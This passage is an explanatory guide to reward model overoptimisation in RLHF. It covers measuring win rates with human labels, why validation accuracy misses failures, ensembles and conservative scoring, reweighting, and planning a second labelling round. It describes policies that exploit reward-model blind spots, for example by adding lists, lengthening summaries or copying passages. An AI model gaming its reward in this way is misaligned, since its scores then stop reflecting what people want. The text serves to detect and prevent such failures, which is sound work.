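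Labelling mistakes also pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If labellers choose the wrong response 16% of the time, a true win rate of 70% will measure about 64%. The check can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of responses will almost certainly appear somewhere in 400 of them, but one that affects 1 response in 1,000 will be absent two times out of three. Even when a fault appears, it may hardly change the win rate, so someone should also read the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests to human evaluation for preference-trained models.

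These comparisons are new human labels on the trained model's responses, so a team that stops collecting labels after the first batch can't use human judgement to find out whether its policy has got worse. A sensible team using a single batch for training therefore pays for a second, much smaller batch as a test. It can later add the test labels to the reward model's training data, but it then needs fresh ones to evaluate the next policy.

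### Why validation accuracy misses the problem

The validation set from step 3 contains only the supervised model's responses. It shows whether the reward model has overfitted or learned too little, but not how well the reward model scores responses that appear only after training.

Suppose one response in 1,000 has some fault, and the reward model always scores a faulty response above a sound one. About 0.2% of validation pairs contain exactly one faulty response, so this mistake lowers validation accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If reinforcement learning then makes the fault appear in half of all responses, half of the new policy's pairs will contain exactly one faulty response, and the same reward model will get all of those pairs wrong.

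Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with similar validation accuracy can rank new responses very differently. They trained five language models from scratch, then turned each into five reward models, using different random seeds at both stages. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The labels were consistent with many ways of scoring unfamiliar responses, and validation accuracy couldn't distinguish between them.

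Validation results still help somewhat in choosing a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size and training data. A reward model with 72% accuracy is a better choice than one with 62%, but 72% accuracy doesn't show that training against the model will go well.

A second reward model fitted to the same labels doesn't solve the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model fitted to those labels and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not learned from them. They found more overoptimisation with PaLM 2, probably because the larger reward model shared some of the smaller ones' mistakes.

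### Getting more from the same labels

A team that can't afford another batch of human labels can use several methods to make its reward model more cautious or fit it more closely to the current policy.

*Ensembles and conservative scoring.* *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a simple reason for caution. If a reward model scores two responses almost equally, but its estimate for the slightly higher one is much less certain, ordinary training favours that response even though the other is safer. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by fitting several reward models to the same labels with different random seeds and checking where their scores disagree. They can then combine the scores in different ways, as in this invented example with five reward models.

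| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The mean favours A because one reward model likes it very much. The other two rules are conservative and favour B.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and five small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels reversed, but the mean did with the noisy labels. Ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the conservative rules also needed a penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward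 model needed 0.2.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results from human labels. Their ensembles usually beat single reward models, particularly when the members had different starting models. When reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the win rate against the supervised model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a starting model, and 90% with five that didn't. But in reinforcement learning, policies still learned faults that every member scored highly. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, so the labels showed no clear preference for them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts.

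An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where its members disagree, and they may all make the same mistake on responses far from the labelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure on school mathematics problems. Using several language models as evaluators made the reward smoother, but with long training the reward kept rising while the policy's true accuracy fell. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives a range of possible scores instead of one. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other measures of uncertainty can fail in the same way as ensembles unless they account for how far a response is from the labelled ones.

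Fisch and colleagues adapted conservative scoring to DPO. They fit a reward model first, then train the policy so that the difference in its log-ratios matches the difference in reward-model scores. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\left[r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1)}\right]^2$$

Training stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them reaches a finite size, as with the soft labels in DP3O. Here, that size is the difference between their reward-model scores. The conservative version trains the policy to match whichever of several reward models fits it best on the current examples, and adds a penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

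The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries by choosing 30,000 training pairs in which people seemed to prefer longer summaries anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. A reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. When the training pairs favoured shorter summaries, although the reward model generally scored longer ones higher, an ensemble of five clearly beat ordinary DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which they had not biased, the ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

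The large gain came from an ensemble that the researchers designed around a known length bias, with each member trained on a different mix of long and short preferences. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement. A team can therefore use this kind of ensemble to protect against a bias only if it already suspects that bias.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, pause PPO training to refit the reward model on the labelled pairs that most resemble the current policy's responses. They have the policy answer the labelled prompts and use a separate model to measure how similar in style each answer is to the labelled responses. They then fine-tune the reward model on the 2,000 closest pairs out of about 75,000 and resume PPO. They tested this on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, and used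 Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the results.

They tried four ways of choosing the closest pairs. After two iterations, the policies trained with those pairs beat one trained with 2,000 ordinary pairs in 53% to 59% of comparisons. Against a policy trained with all 75,000, two of the four won 55% of the time and the other two won only 41%. No people judged the responses. The method also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, since it had to search all 75,000 labeled pairs to find the closest 2,000. It can only select pairs already in the batch, and even the closest may be far from what the policy now writes.

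*Reweighting.* Ackermann and colleagues keep the whole batch but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2)}$$

If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The researchers reason that a reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere. Even with unlimited labels, one fitted to the supervised model's responses is only the best compromise for those responses, and a different compromise would suit the current policy better. They refit the reward model with the new weights every 100,000 training samples. They also change the penalty to measure movement from the latest policy instead of from the supervised model.

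On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano did both instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. In a single-run test, PPO reached 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. True weights would vary enormously from pair to pair, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become 22,000 times as likely then counted at most about 1% more than an unchanged pair. Powers up to 30 times larger gave no consistent improvement. Weakening the original penalty didn't match the full method, so moving the penalty's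 reference point seems useful in itself.

Reweighting also requires the probability of every labelled response under the model that wrote it. A team that samples from several checkpoints has to keep them all, and can't easily use public datasets whose sources are unknown. The theoretical bound on the method's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, the team needs four times as many labels to keep the same guarantee. Reweighting can't correct for a new habit that doesn't appear in any of the batch's responses.

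*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses that gap by adapting the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. This exposes the reward model to the new responses, but it still has no human labels for them.

### When to pay for a second round

The clearest sign that training has over-optimized the reward model is a human win rate that peaks and then falls while the reward-model score keeps rising. If the checkpoint at the peak is good enough for the product, the team can release it and stop. A second round is worth considering if the win rate peaks before the model is good enough, for example when the best checkpoint wins only 55% of comparisons.

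The team can also use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate for each checkpoint, then compare that with the win rate from human judgments. The human-judged rate normally falls somewhat short of the prediction, because selecting by a noisy score favours responses that the score overrates. A gap that grows from one checkpoint to the next, say from 5 points to 25, suggests that the reward model is losing accuracy as the policy changes.

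Simple counts can give an earlier warning and take little compute. A program can track average length, lists, copied passages and the number of figures in each response, and compare them with the labelled batch. A large change means that the policy is writing kinds of responses that few labels cover, though this isn't necessarily bad, since people may like longer answers. Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is also a warning, but the models can agree and still be wrong.

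Other failures need different fixes. If the first checkpoints are already no better than the supervised model, the policy has hardly changed, and the problem is more likely to be in the labels, the reward model or the training settings. If people reject the trained policy's responses for reasons the instructions didn't cover, the team should change the instructions before it buys more labels.

A small second round should concentrate on whatever the check found. There is little direct evidence on how best to divide the labels, but the way reward models learn offers some guidance. With 2,000 labels, a team might use half on responses from the best checkpoint and half on responses from a later one that has clearly trained too long, because the reward model's mistakes are exaggerated there. Many of the pairs should compare a response that has the fault with one that doesn't, which could come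 from the supervised model. The reward model learns only from the differences between two responses, so it can't learn to avoid unwanted lists from a pair in which both responses are full of them.

The team should then refit the reward model on the old and new labels together and restart the policy from the supervised model. This combination worked best in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. With 2,000 new labels among 10,000 old ones, counting the new ones more than once may help. Testing the refitted reward model on a few hundred new labels held out of training would show whether it now ranks such pairs correctly. The new policy needs its own human check, which takes about 400 more labels.

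Teams that hire a labelling company have to plan for this early. Lambert notes that these companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a team may not be able to postpone part of an order if later labels turn out to be more useful. A team can keep a second round possible by reserving 2,000 or 3,000 labels at the start, for delivery after the first policy finishes training. If that policy passes its check, the team can use them to measure the win rate more precisely or to label prompts that the first batch covered poorly.
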